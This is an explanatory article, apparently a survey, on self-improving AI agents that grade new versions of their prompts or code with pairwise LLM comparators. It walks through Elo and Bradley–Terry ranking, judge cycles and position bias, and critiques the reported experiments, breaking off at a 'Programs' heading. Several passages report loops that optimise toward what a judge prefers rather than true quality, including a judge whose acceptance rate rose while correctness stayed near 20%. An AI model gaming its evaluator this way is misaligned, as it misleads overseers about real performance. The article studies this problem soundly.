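# Self-improving agents that grade themselves through learned pairwise comparators

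## How an agent can improve by comparing its own versions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads the state of its task, acts by calling a tool or writing a message, looks at the result, and repeats this until a stopping rule ends the run. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that makes this possible, such as prompts, tool definitions, stored notes and control code. Since a harness is text and code, and language models can write both, an agent can draft a new version of its own harness. Something then has to decide whether the new version is better.

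Some self-improving agents use a comparator, a model that receives two candidates and picks the better one. Its choice replaces an external reward, which is any measure of success from outside the loop, such as a test score or a human rating.

### Propose, gate, select

Suppose an agent summarizes documents, and its harness is a single line: "Summarize this document in five sentences." *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes how such an agent evolves in three steps. A mutator, often a language model itself, takes the current version (the parent) and writes a modified version (the child). The child might read: "Summarize this document in five sentences. Put the main finding first and copy every figure exactly." A gate accepts or rejects the child. A selector then picks the next parent from the pool of accepted versions, and the cycle starts again.

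To decide whether to accept a new prompt, the agent runs the old and new prompts on a few documents, and the comparator reads each document with its two summaries. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a study of judges that favour their own outputs, gives the wording of one such request, in which the model receives a news article and two summaries and must reply with only "1" or "2". Liu and colleagues used three examples per round, which gave only three verdicts on each child, and accepted the child if it won at least as many verdicts as the parent. The summarizer's new prompt would therefore need at least two wins.

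The comparator in this example reads the summaries but never the prompts. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) also withheld the prompts from its comparator, so that it would judge a prompt's output rather than its wording. This precaution makes sense because an instruction such as "Copy every figure exactly" looks like an improvement even if the agent still garbles the figures.

Not every system keeps the three steps separate. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the best prompt so far. One model receives that prompt with its outputs on three sample questions and writes a replacement. Another model compares the new outputs with the old over four randomized rounds, and the system keeps the winning prompt. This comparison serves as both gate and selector, and a full run of ten rounds costs about 15 cents. PrefPO draws two prompts from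 a pool, compares their outputs, and has a model rewrite the losing prompt using the comparator's written feedback. It has no gate during the search, so the rewrite joins the pool whatever its quality, and PrefPO chooses a final prompt only at the end.

### Why builders give up the external reward

The conventional gate accepts the child if r(child) > r(parent), where r is a task score. Scores show how much better the child is, so a builder can weigh the improvement against its cost, which a bare verdict of "better" doesn't allow. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports a case where the child scored 0.944 against the parent's 0.927 on one set of tasks and tied at 1.000 on another. The gate rejected the child because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5.

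Selecting versions by score can also fail. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes the common "greedy" gate, which accepts any child that beats its parent on a fixed validation set. On a small set, a worse child can win by luck, and reusing the same examples every round makes overfitting more likely. The damage can persist because later versions build on the bad one. A comparator that uses three documents has the same sampling problem and also makes its own mistakes.

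Builders turn to comparators mostly because of cost. To score the summarizer, someone would have to write a model summary or a checklist of facts for every test document, and a rule for marking against it. Liu and colleagues point out that labelling one example can cost more than running the agent on it, and that a handful of good and bad outputs is often easy to collect even when a set large enough for a reliable reward is not. Xiang and colleagues add that open-ended tasks may not have a correct answer. They also argue that numerical scores need many samples to become stable, while a comparison shows a direction for improvement from very few.

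Pairwise judging is also attractive because it seems easier than scoring. A pointwise judge rates one summary at a time, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 10, which requires a stable standard for a 7. A pairwise judge only has to pick the better of two summaries. Builders took this argument from work on human raters.

### From human preferences to model verdicts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game players without a hand-written reward. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to choose the better one, or to mark them as equal or impossible to compare. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. The policy, which is the model whose behaviour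 is to improve, learned to get high scores from the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Liu and colleagues cite this work when they call pairwise judgment "generally easier and more stable" than absolute scoring. Their claim goes further than the original finding, which concerned people watching short clips and does not show whether a language model reading two summaries has the same advantage.

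In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments. They gave the model a harmful request and two possible responses, and asked it in multiple-choice form which response was better according to a written principle. They used about ten such principles, whereas work in the field usually relied on tens of thousands of human labels. Humans still labeled responses for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on both sets of labels and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

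*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely a model's preferences match people's. It distinguished pairwise comparison, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did a lot to gain acceptance for prompted judges. However, it measures agreement with what people liked, on chatbot answers that nobody had optimized to score well with GPT-4. In a self-improvement loop, answers are optimized to score well with the judge from the first round.

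The last step was to move the comparator from model training to the gate of an agent's loop. Liu and colleagues present their system as the first to replace the task reward there with a pairwise judge, but Xiang and colleagues' algorithm seems to have done so in 2025, though only for prompts. Liu and colleagues apply the idea more broadly, fitting the comparator into three existing engines that evolve prompts or code. In one variant, the comparator's verdicts also drive the selector, so the search uses no external reward. In a milder variant for prompts, the comparator controls the gate, but validation scores still pick the next parent. "Reward-free" can therefore describe either one step of a loop or the whole loop.

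### Trained comparators and prompted ones

The preference model in Constitutional AI was trained on pairs of outputs but scores one output at a time. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) defines a preference model as one trained to assign a numerical score to any given output. To compare two summaries, a builder scores each separately and picks the one with the higher score. This makes the model a pointwise judge, so measurements of its errors do not necessarily apply to a model that is given both summaries at once.

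Builders can also train a model to read both versions and compare them. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), the model receives an instruction and two responses, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. It is trained on its own judgments of synthetic examples. The option that takes the least effort involves no training. Liu and colleagues prompt a general language model with frozen weights to make the comparison, in some variants including three worked examples in the prompt.

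Two more properties matter whichever kind of comparator a builder uses. A comparator is reference-free if it has no correct answer to check against. The summarizer's comparator has the source document, which helps, but it has no list of what a good summary must contain. A loop is self-paired if the same model produces and judges the candidates. Liu and colleagues used this setup by default in their main prompt experiments, but they also tried comparators from other model families. Chen and colleagues warn that when the generator and evaluator share weights, their biases correlate. If the summarizing model misreads a table, a comparator built on the same model may misread it the same way and miss the error.

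### What the loop changes

The loops described so far edit the agent's prompts or code and leave the model's weights unchanged, so they also work on models available only through a paid API. Because the edits are readable, someone can find and delete the sentence about copying figures if it turns out to do harm.

A loop can instead change the model's weights. The builder keeps the winning and losing summaries as a pair and trains the model to make outputs like the winner more likely and outputs like the loser less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common algorithm for this. The improvement stays with the model even under a different prompt. Chen and colleagues note that the quality of the signal the system generates for itself limits the improvement. A mistaken preference is also much harder to locate in the weights than a bad line is in a prompt.

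The comparator can change as well. Sometimes this is intended, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, where each round of training is meant to produce a better judge. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), which deals with robots and driving systems, allows for an improver that updates the loop's judge along with the policy. The change can also be a side effect. If the same weights are used to write and judge the summaries, training the writer also changes the judge.

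A comparator's standard can change even when its weights are frozen. In one variant by Liu and colleagues, a language model reviews recent gate decisions every ten rounds and picks one of three rubrics for the comparator. Under the accuracy rubric, the comparator judges only which final answer is better. Under the holistic rubric, it also considers completeness, clarity and formatting. Runs started with the accuracy rubric and tended to move towards the holistic one. A summary that had to win on its facts in round 5 could therefore win partly on its formatting in round 50.

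Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also modifies its own criteria. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fit the bounded category. A frozen, self-paired comparator fits neither description well because it is fixed but hardly external.

### Apparent and true quality

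A comparator measures how good a candidate appears to be. *Keep or Roll Back?* distinguishes the gain the loop reports, which is the judge's average score for the child minus its average score for the parent, from the true task score, which depends on whether the robot did the job. That judge scores policies one at a time, but the distinction also applies to pairs. For the summarizer, true quality is whether a reader who relies on the summary ends up with correct beliefs about the document, while the comparator ranks summaries by whether they seem likely to do this. Choosing the summary that looks better selects for accuracy as long as accurate summaries also look better. If the comparator ranks a confident sentence with a wrong figure above a hedged sentence with the right one, the loop will collect prompts that produce confident sentences.

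Comparators do make this kind of mistake. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. A lack of mathematical ability does not fully explain these failures, because GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems when asked separately but was misled by the answers it was comparing. The test was very small and the model is old.

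To find out what a loop does with such mistakes, researchers need an external check, meaning evidence that neither the agent nor its comparator produces, such as known answers, unit tests or human labels. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own reference-free verdicts about grade-school mathematics, with its written reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while exact-match checks withheld from the judge put the share correct at about 0.20 throughout. The difference between the two shares, called the judge-truth gap, reached 0.74. Zhou's judge was pointwise, meaning that it assessed each answer on its own rather than comparing two.

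Xiang and colleagues got a much better result from pairwise verdicts. On five benchmarks with known answers, their prompts averaged 66.9 without the loop ever using those answers, against 66.6 for the best competing method that did use them. Optimizing for the comparator's verdicts raised true quality about as well as optimizing for a real score. But Xiang and colleagues ran ten rounds of edits to a prompt, while Zhou trained the weights of a model that was wrong four times out of five, against a judge that saw one answer at a time. The two experiments differ in so many ways that a builder can't tell from this comparison alone which difference determines whether the comparator's verdicts keep matching true quality.

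## Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

A gate uses one verdict at a time, such as whether a new summarizing prompt is better than the old one. But a selector may have to choose among thirty accepted prompts, most pairs of which have never been compared. Ranking methods give each prompt a score and use the scores to predict the missing comparisons.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. It gives each version i a positive strength θᵢ and sets the probability that the comparator prefers version i to version j at

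P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A version with strength 3 should therefore beat a version with strength 1 three times out of four. Many papers use the logarithm of the strength, sᵢ = ln θᵢ. The probability that version i beats version j is then σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which equals ½ at zero and approaches 1 as x grows. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable.

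Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use the same curve but change after every match, so nothing needs refitting. Liu and colleagues use them in the variant of their system that does without external rewards. If the child has rating R_c and its opponent has rating R_o, the child's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_o − R_c)/400))

and its rating after the match is

R_c + k(S − E)

The result S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The step size k limits how far one result can move a rating. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of 10 to 1.

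Suppose the parent and child both start at 1600, with k = 32. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so a win adds 32 × 0.5 = 16 points to the child's rating. The child is now at 1616 and the parent at 1584. The child's next opponent is rated 1700, which is 84 points higher, so the child's expected score is 0.38. A win would add 19.8 points and take it to 1635.8, while a loss would subtract only 12.2, because surprising results change ratings more than expected ones.

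### Weights, priors and the next comparison

In Liu and colleagues' main version, Soft Elo, each new child is matched against its parent and three random members of the pool. The comparator gives a verdict on each of three examples per match, so the child's rating is updated twelve times. The selector then samples the next parent, favoring higher-rated versions.

Soft Elo also multiplies k by a confidence weight c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.8, the child's first win above would earn 12.8 points instead of 16. The weight is the average probability that the agent gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) of its response in the previous round. It measures the agent's confidence in its own writing, not the comparator's confidence in its verdict. If these probabilities aren't available for a model, Liu and colleagues use Plain Elo, with c = 1 and k = 64.

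Refitting all the strengths together makes better use of sparse results. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) applies this method to coding agents that rewrite their own source code. The agents form a tree in which each child is a modified version of its parent. The comparator judges two agents at a time from their code, and each new agent is compared with at most ten of the strongest existing ones. A matrix W stores the results, where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times agent i beat agent j.

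A newcomer that has won all its comparisons causes trouble here, because the fit improves without limit as its strength rises. Fu and colleagues therefore add λ imaginary wins in each direction to every pair. With λ = 1, a 3–0 record between two agents counts as 4–1, and the winner's strength is four times the loser's instead of infinite. The program finds the strengths by repeatedly replacing each θᵢ with

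Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ + λ) / Σⱼ [(Wᵢⱼ + Wⱼᵢ + 2λ) / (θᵢ + θⱼ)]

where the sums run over all other agents j. The values settle when each agent's expected number of wins, given its opponents, equals the number on record. After each pass the program rescales the strengths so that they average 1.

The search then discards the strengths and keeps only the ranks. It chooses agent i as the next parent with probability proportional to

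exp(−α·r_b − β·r_a − η·ln(1 + v))

Here r_b is the agent's rank according to the comparator, r_a is its rank on a coding benchmark, and v is the number of times it has already served as a parent. Fu and colleagues set the weights α, β and η to 1, so each place down the comparator's ranking cuts an agent's chance of being selected to about 37% of what it was. The benchmark rank gives this loop an external check. Until an agent's own benchmark result is available, the loop uses its parent's score, so the comparator can guide the search before the slow test finishes.

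A single strength value also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks this uncertainty in a self-paired loop that improves answers to one question at a time. Each answer's log-strength starts with a prior, a bell curve centred on zero, which the verdicts shift and narrow. Since the exact result is hard to compute, the program uses a Laplace approximation, a bell curve centred on the most probable value, with a width that depends on how sharply the probability falls away from that peak.

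The program uses the widths of the answers' curves to help choose which comparison to run next. In Double Thompson Sampling, it draws a random value from every answer's curve and picks the answer with the highest value. It then draws again to pick an opponent. Duel-Evolve approximates this by making one set of draws and pairing off the answers with the highest values.

Suppose answer A has an estimated log-strength of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, B has 0.6 with 0.8, and C has −1.0 with 0.2. B's draw will exceed A's about 31% of the time, and C's draw almost never will. Most comparisons therefore go to A and B, where another verdict could change the leader. Karlekar and colleagues also stop comparing any answer whose optimistic estimate is below the highest pessimistic estimate among the answers.

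### Counting wins

Ranking a small group of candidates requires no fitted model, because the comparator can judge every pair. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model this way on groups of its own responses. The model compares each pair several times, with the order reversed in half of the comparisons, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Ou and colleagues call this the Copeland method. Strictly, a Copeland count is the number of opponents a candidate beats, but the two methods give the same ranking when each pair gets one verdict.

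Their example has four responses. The first beats the second and third, the second beats the third and fourth, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first. The rewards are 67%, 67%, 33% and 33%. Every win counts equally here, so the fourth gets no extra credit for beating the first, which is tied for the highest reward.

The example also contains a contradictory cycle: the first response beats the second, the second beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first. Copeland counting, which Ou and colleagues say resolves such cycles, produces an order but can't show which of the three verdicts was wrong, if any was. SERL then rewards the judge for verdicts that match the order and penalizes it for those that don't. The judge is therefore penalized for preferring the fourth response to the first, even if the fourth was better.

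### Differences without a level

Adding 100 points to every Elo rating changes no predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Each system fixes its scale with a convention that gives no information about how good any version is, such as a starting value of 1600, an average strength of 1, or a prior centred on zero.

In an Elo system with equal and opposite updates, the loser's rating falls by as much as the winner's rises. Every new version starts at 1600, so the average rating of all the versions a run has produced stays at 1600 whether the summaries get better or worse.

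A chain of wins has the same limitation. Suppose that ten successive prompts each beat their predecessor 60% of the time. Each step is worth about 70 Elo points, so the last prompt leads the original by 704 points and should win 98% of direct comparisons with it. This predicts only the comparator's verdicts, and every summary from either prompt might still contain a wrong figure.

A single number also hides trade-offs. Fu and colleagues give the example of a change that helps an agent with long debugging sessions but hurts it on simple syntax repairs. Another change might do the opposite and receive the same strength.

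### Does beating the last version mean improvement?

The loops that need the least computation don't build a ranking. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares each version's output only with that of its predecessor. A round then takes one run of the agent and one comparison per task, whereas comparing ten versions with each other takes 45 comparisons. Lee and colleagues argue that this "noisy local ascent" still moves in the right direction.

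Their argument assumes that each version H has a utility u(H), and that

P(H beats H′) = σ(u(H) − u(H′))

where σ can be any strictly increasing function with σ(0) = ½. The Bradley–Terry model is one case. Suppose the new version's true probability of beating its predecessor is above ½. Then σ of the difference in utility is greater than σ(0), and since σ always increases, the difference must be positive. The new version therefore has the higher utility. It also has a better chance than its predecessor against any third version, because its lead over that version is larger or its deficit smaller. One comparison with a neighbour can thus stand in for comparisons with the whole field.

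The algebra is correct, but it applies to the true win probability, which the loop can't measure directly. A child with a true probability of 45% still has a 43% chance of winning at least two verdicts out of three. Lee and colleagues try to reduce this problem by giving the whole history of verdicts to the model that writes the next version. More comparisons would also help, but they would not justify the assumption that a single utility underlies all the verdicts.

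Suppose a comparator prefers whichever summary is better on at least two of three criteria, and three versions of the summarizer rank as follows on those criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| Completeness | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Brevity | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 2 |

Version 2 beats version 1 on accuracy and completeness, and version 3 beats version 2 on accuracy and brevity, but version 1 beats version 3 on completeness and brevity. The first two results require u(3) > u(2) > u(1), and the last requires u(1) > u(3), so no set of utilities fits all three. A loop that compares only consecutive versions would record two improvements and would not detect the cycle. If the next rewrite restored version 1, the loop would record a third improvement even though it had returned to the version it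 started with.

Ratings don't reveal a cycle in the comparator's preferences. Suppose it prefers version 2 to version 1, version 3 to version 2, and version 1 to version 3, each 60% of the time. From the first two results, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that version 3 will beat version 1 in 69% of comparisons, but version 3 actually wins only 40%. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the model gives the versions the same strength, as it would if they were equally good.

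Real measurements can produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a search for them in results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects, treating metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters on each pair of language models. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three metrics produced a cycle. Because the search tried every set of three, the result shows that cycles are easy to find but gives little indication of how common they are.

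### How often model judges contradict themselves

A comparator that flipped a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two real comparators against this baseline. They took three language models' answers to the same instructions, had the comparator judge each pair in both orders, and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as comparator, 4.0% of instructions produced a contradiction when the three models differed widely in quality, and 8.5% did when they were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% in every case, slightly below the 25% expected from coin flips.

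Parents and children are often close in quality, so the 8.5% is probably the better estimate for a self-improvement loop. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they tested once they averaged each pair's results over all instructions. Only milder inconsistencies remained. For example, one model won 72% of its comparisons with another, while the other win rates implied 68%. A gate that judges three examples does much less averaging.

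Newer judges don't reliably produce fewer cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Position bias, the tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears, causes many of these cycles. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges chose between news summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the order reversed the preference in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Among triples in which all three preferences survived the swap, at most 1.7% were cycles. But in the worst cases, only 117 to 161 of 800 triples met that condition. Requiring agreement in both orders removes most contradictions largely by leaving close pairs undecided.

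Repeating comparisons averages out random errors but not systematic ones, so it matters whether the remaining cycles are random. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles in up to 6.7% of samples, attributes them mainly to random error, and removes the offending verdicts to recover a consensus ranking. That explanation depends on an assumed noise model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption. If the verdicts came from a single ordering plus independent noise, and i usually beat j and j usually beat k, then i's win rate against k should be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. Every model tested broke this rule on every dataset, by more than such noise could explain. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas, though, where a model's preferences may be less orderly than its opinions about summaries. Xu and colleagues'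 results also suggest that the cycles are partly systematic, since GPT-4-Turbo produced some even where the order of presentation made no difference.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) offers a check that needs no correct answers. This check, the coefficient of consistency, is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the maximum possible. The verdicts on SERL's four responses contain two cycles, the maximum for four items, so their coefficient is 0, yet the win counts still produce a ranking.

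Pokharel and colleagues applied the coefficient to three small open models that ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The cycle rate stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew, but a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths predicts that it should fall towards zero. This is weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry than it seems, because the smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones, so their average cycle rate would have stayed the same whatever process produced the verdicts.

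The comparison of models is more useful. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets and Qwen had the most on three of them, but Qwen's rankings were always the most stable from one run to the next. Having few cycles or stable rankings doesn't make a comparator accurate, since one that always preferred the alphabetically earlier summary would have no cycles and perfect stability.

Builders can reduce the damage by comparing each version with several others. Xu and colleagues ranked models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, then repeated this with other opponents. Only 20% of the models kept the same position across all 20 opponents. They recommend comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model or, to make fewer comparisons, placing each new model by a kind of binary search through the existing ranking. In a pool of 30 versions, the search takes about five opponents.

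### A best policy when no version is best

In a three-way cycle every version loses to another, so the comparator's preferences don't pick out a best one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the best policy in a way that survives this:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

P(π beats π′) is the probability that the comparator prefers an output from policy π to one from policy π′. The maximin rule finds the rival that does best against each policy, then chooses the policy with the highest probability of beating its own strongest rival. No policy can guarantee a probability above ½, because a rival could copy it. If policies may choose at random, von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that some policy guarantees ½. Two players who both use that policy are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by switching.

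If each preference among the three summarizing prompts from earlier holds 60% of the time, a builder who always uses version 1 loses 60% of comparisons to version 2. A builder who instead picks one of the three at random for each document wins 50% of comparisons, on average, against any single version. Against version 1, for example, the random choice wins 50% of the time when it picks version 1, 60% when it picks version 2 and 40% when it picks version 3, which averages 50%.

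*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this solution the minimax winner. If a single reward explains all the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy with the highest reward. In the paper's example of a cycle, options a and d tie on wins, so a Copeland count needs an arbitrary tie-break. The minimax winner mixes a, c and d equally and never uses b.

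Mixing also makes the solution less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. A policy trained to maximize a fitted reward gives everyone the same answer when one group is slightly smaller than the others, and switches completely to a different answer when that group is slightly larger. The equilibrium shifts gradually, for instance from equal thirds to 35%, 35% and 30%.

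Swamy and colleagues show that a model can approach the minimax winner by playing against itself. It samples several outputs, the comparator judges each pair, and each output's reward is the share of the others that it beats. SERL calculates rewards in much the same way. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, so the final policy may not be close to the minimax winner. Munos and colleagues train the model against a blend of its current and initial policies. In the simple setting they analyse, the final policy does converge, but to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes moving far from the initial model.

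For a loop that edits prompts, the equilibrium may mean running a randomly chosen prompt on each document, which is little help to a builder who has to release just one. The equilibrium also treats all of the comparator's preferences as equally worth satisfying. Version 3 was the most accurate summarizer in the table, but under the equilibrium it would run on only a third of the documents.

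## Loops that rewrite prompts and code on a comparator's verdict

A comparator can rank versions consistently and still put a poor one first, so only experiments can show whether these loops produce better agents. By late 2026 researchers had tried them on prompts, programs, single answers and whole teams of agents. Most of the results are favourable, but nearly all of the experiments relied partly on labels or test scores.

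### A pairwise gate for existing engines

Liu and colleagues changed how three published engines accept a child. GEPA evolves prompts by having a language model read records of the agent's attempts, analyze what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. ADRS and ShinkaEvolve evolve programs. All three normally use a task score both to decide whether to accept a child and to pick the next parent.

The new gate, which Liu and colleagues call a "pairwise validator", uses the same vote over three training examples as the summarizer's loop. The comparator's sampling temperature is zero, so repeating a call should give the same result. The comparator is called only once per example, so it receives each pair in only one order.

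Liu and colleagues tried six variants. The simplest, Direct, gives the comparator only the input and the two outputs. Two few-shot variants each add three worked examples, but only one variant labels their quality. Adaptive Focus adds a rubric, which another model chooses again every ten rounds without seeing any scores. In these four variants, GEPA still picks parents by their scores on 30 labelled validation examples.

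Plain Elo and Soft Elo replace those scores with Elo ratings. A prompt rated 200 points above another is about 2.7 times as likely to become the next parent.

The main experiments used four tasks. In HotpotQA, the agent answers questions that require combining facts from several documents. In IFBench, it follows instructions with constraints that a program can check. In HoVer, it judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in PUPA, it rewords a text to remove personal details. Liu and colleagues ran each task with five agents: Qwen3-8B with and without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b. All these loops were self-paired.

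With Qwen3-8B, Soft Elo scored 60.0% on HoVer, compared with 50.0% for the original GEPA with its full reward. On HotpotQA, Soft Elo scored 59.3% and GEPA scored 77.0%. The table shows how each variant did across all 20 pairings of task and agent, with the average difference from GEPA in percentage points.

| Variant | What the comparator sees besides the input and outputs | How the engine picks parents | Pairings that match or beat GEPA | Average difference |
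|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Validation scores | 12 of 20 | +0.2 |
| Few-shot without labels | Three examples | Validation scores | 8 of 20 | −1.2 |
| Few-shot with labels | Three labelled examples | Validation scores | 14 of 20 | +3.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | A changing rubric | Validation scores | 17 of 20 | +3.2 |
| Plain Elo | Nothing | Ratings | 13 of 20 | +0.7 |
| Soft Elo | Nothing | Ratings | 13 of 20 | +0.6 |

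Liu and colleagues emphasize the more flattering result that in each of the 20 pairings, the best of the six variants matches or beats GEPA. But this gives the comparator six attempts to GEPA's one. If all seven methods were equally good and differed only by luck, the best of the six would still win about 17 of the 20 pairings. A builder has to choose a variant before knowing the results, so the scores of the individual variants are a better guide.

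Soft Elo beat GEPA in 12 pairings, tied in one and lost seven, which suggests that a comparator's ratings can, on average, guide the search about as well as a task score. Only the variants that kept validation scores for picking parents made larger gains, of about three points. Plain Elo did just as well as Soft Elo without its confidence weighting.

Some large losses don't show in the average. Direct and Soft Elo give the comparator the same information but pick parents differently. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, Direct scored 77.2% and Soft Elo 59.3%, so the loss seems to come from the selector, not the gate. On HoVer the order reversed, with 50.0% for Direct and 60.0% for Soft Elo. Liu and colleagues suggest that ratings help when the validation set is noisy, but a builder can't use this to tell in advance which kind of task they have.

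### How much the labels still helped

Soft Elo is supposed to run without any reward, but Liu and colleagues report the test accuracy of the prompt that scored best on a labelled validation set. They did the same for every method on the prompt tasks, so the comparison with GEPA is fair, but a builder without labels couldn't choose a prompt this way. The builder would have to use the prompt with the highest rating, and Liu and colleagues don't report that prompt's accuracy.

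The choice matters because the pools are large. The best Soft Elo prompt for HoVer came from a pool of 189 candidates. In a HotpotQA run with the Direct gate, the winning prompt was number 25 in a pool of 180, so the gate accepted about 150 more prompts after it, none of which did better on the validation set.

Judging by the pool sizes, the gate accepted about half the children in both the HotpotQA run, which lasted 350 rounds, and the HoVer run, which lasted 375. Runs on IFBench and PUPA had similar rates. A gate that flipped a coin for each verdict would also accept about half. Half the children may really have been better than their parents, so the acceptance rate doesn't prove that the comparator was guessing. But the study has no control run with a random gate, so it's hard to know how much of the result comes from the comparator and how much from writing nearly 200 prompts and using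 the validation labels to pick the best.

It's also unclear whether the comparator fully replaced the task score at GEPA's gate. An appendix places the comparator after GEPA's own check that the child scores better on the three training examples, and a diagram there shows that a child must pass both tests before its full evaluation. But in a worked cost example, the comparator judges all 350 children, which suggests that it replaced GEPA's check. If both tests were used, labels filtered the children in every variant, including Soft Elo.

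The test sets are small enough for luck to matter. HoVer's has 50 questions, so Soft Elo's ten-point gain amounts to five questions. PUPA's has 30. One PUPA prompt scored 70.4% when Liu and colleagues retested it, but a later rerun of the variant that had produced it reached only 60.9%. The 20-point gains on AIME, a mathematics competition, come from three problems out of 15.

Repeated runs suggest that Soft Elo's loss to GEPA on HotpotQA is more reliable than its gain on HoVer. Liu and colleagues ran Soft Elo with Qwen3-8B twelve times on each task, using four rating step sizes and three random seeds. On HotpotQA, the best run reached 74.4%, below GEPA's 77.0%. On HoVer, seven runs beat GEPA's 50.0%, two tied and three fell below it. At the standard step size, all three HoVer runs beat GEPA, scoring 56%, 58% and 60%. GEPA's figures come from single runs, so how much they vary between runs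 is unknown.

Liu and colleagues also gave prompts evolved with Qwen3-8B to other agents, to test whether the prompts captured the task or only suited that model. In twelve transfers, the borrowed prompt beat the new agent's own GEPA prompt four times, tied once and lost seven times. The PUPA prompt raised gpt-oss-20b from 58.8% to 83.8%, but Gemma-4 scored 47.2% with the borrowed IFBench prompt and 88.9% with its own. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that the prompts largely transfer.

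Without the reward, the first four variants needed about 1.7 times as many model calls as GEPA, and the Elo variants about 2.4 times as many. This approach removes the need for labels and reward design, provided the builder can do without the validation set.

### Comparators from other model families

A self-paired loop might do well because the comparator shares the agent's preferences. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping Qwen3-8B as the agent and replacing the comparator with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma-4. The best of the six variants matched or beat GEPA on all four tasks with Haiku and on three with Gemma. On the fourth, PUPA, the best variant with Gemma scored 60.1% against GEPA's 62.1%.

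The separate variants are less stable. Adaptive Focus beat GEPA on four tasks as a self-paired loop, three with Haiku and two with Gemma. Soft Elo beat it on two tasks as a self-paired loop, three with Haiku and two with Gemma. Soft Elo's gain over GEPA on HoVer shrank from ten points to two with Haiku and three with Gemma. Its loss to GEPA on HotpotQA hardly changed, with scores of 59.1% with Haiku and 60.3% with Gemma, which is further evidence that the selector caused the loss.

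Changing the comparator makes it unlikely that the gains depend on self-pairing, but it can't rule out errors that all three models share. The evidence that the accepted prompts were better comes from the known answers in the test set, not from the change of comparator.

### Programs

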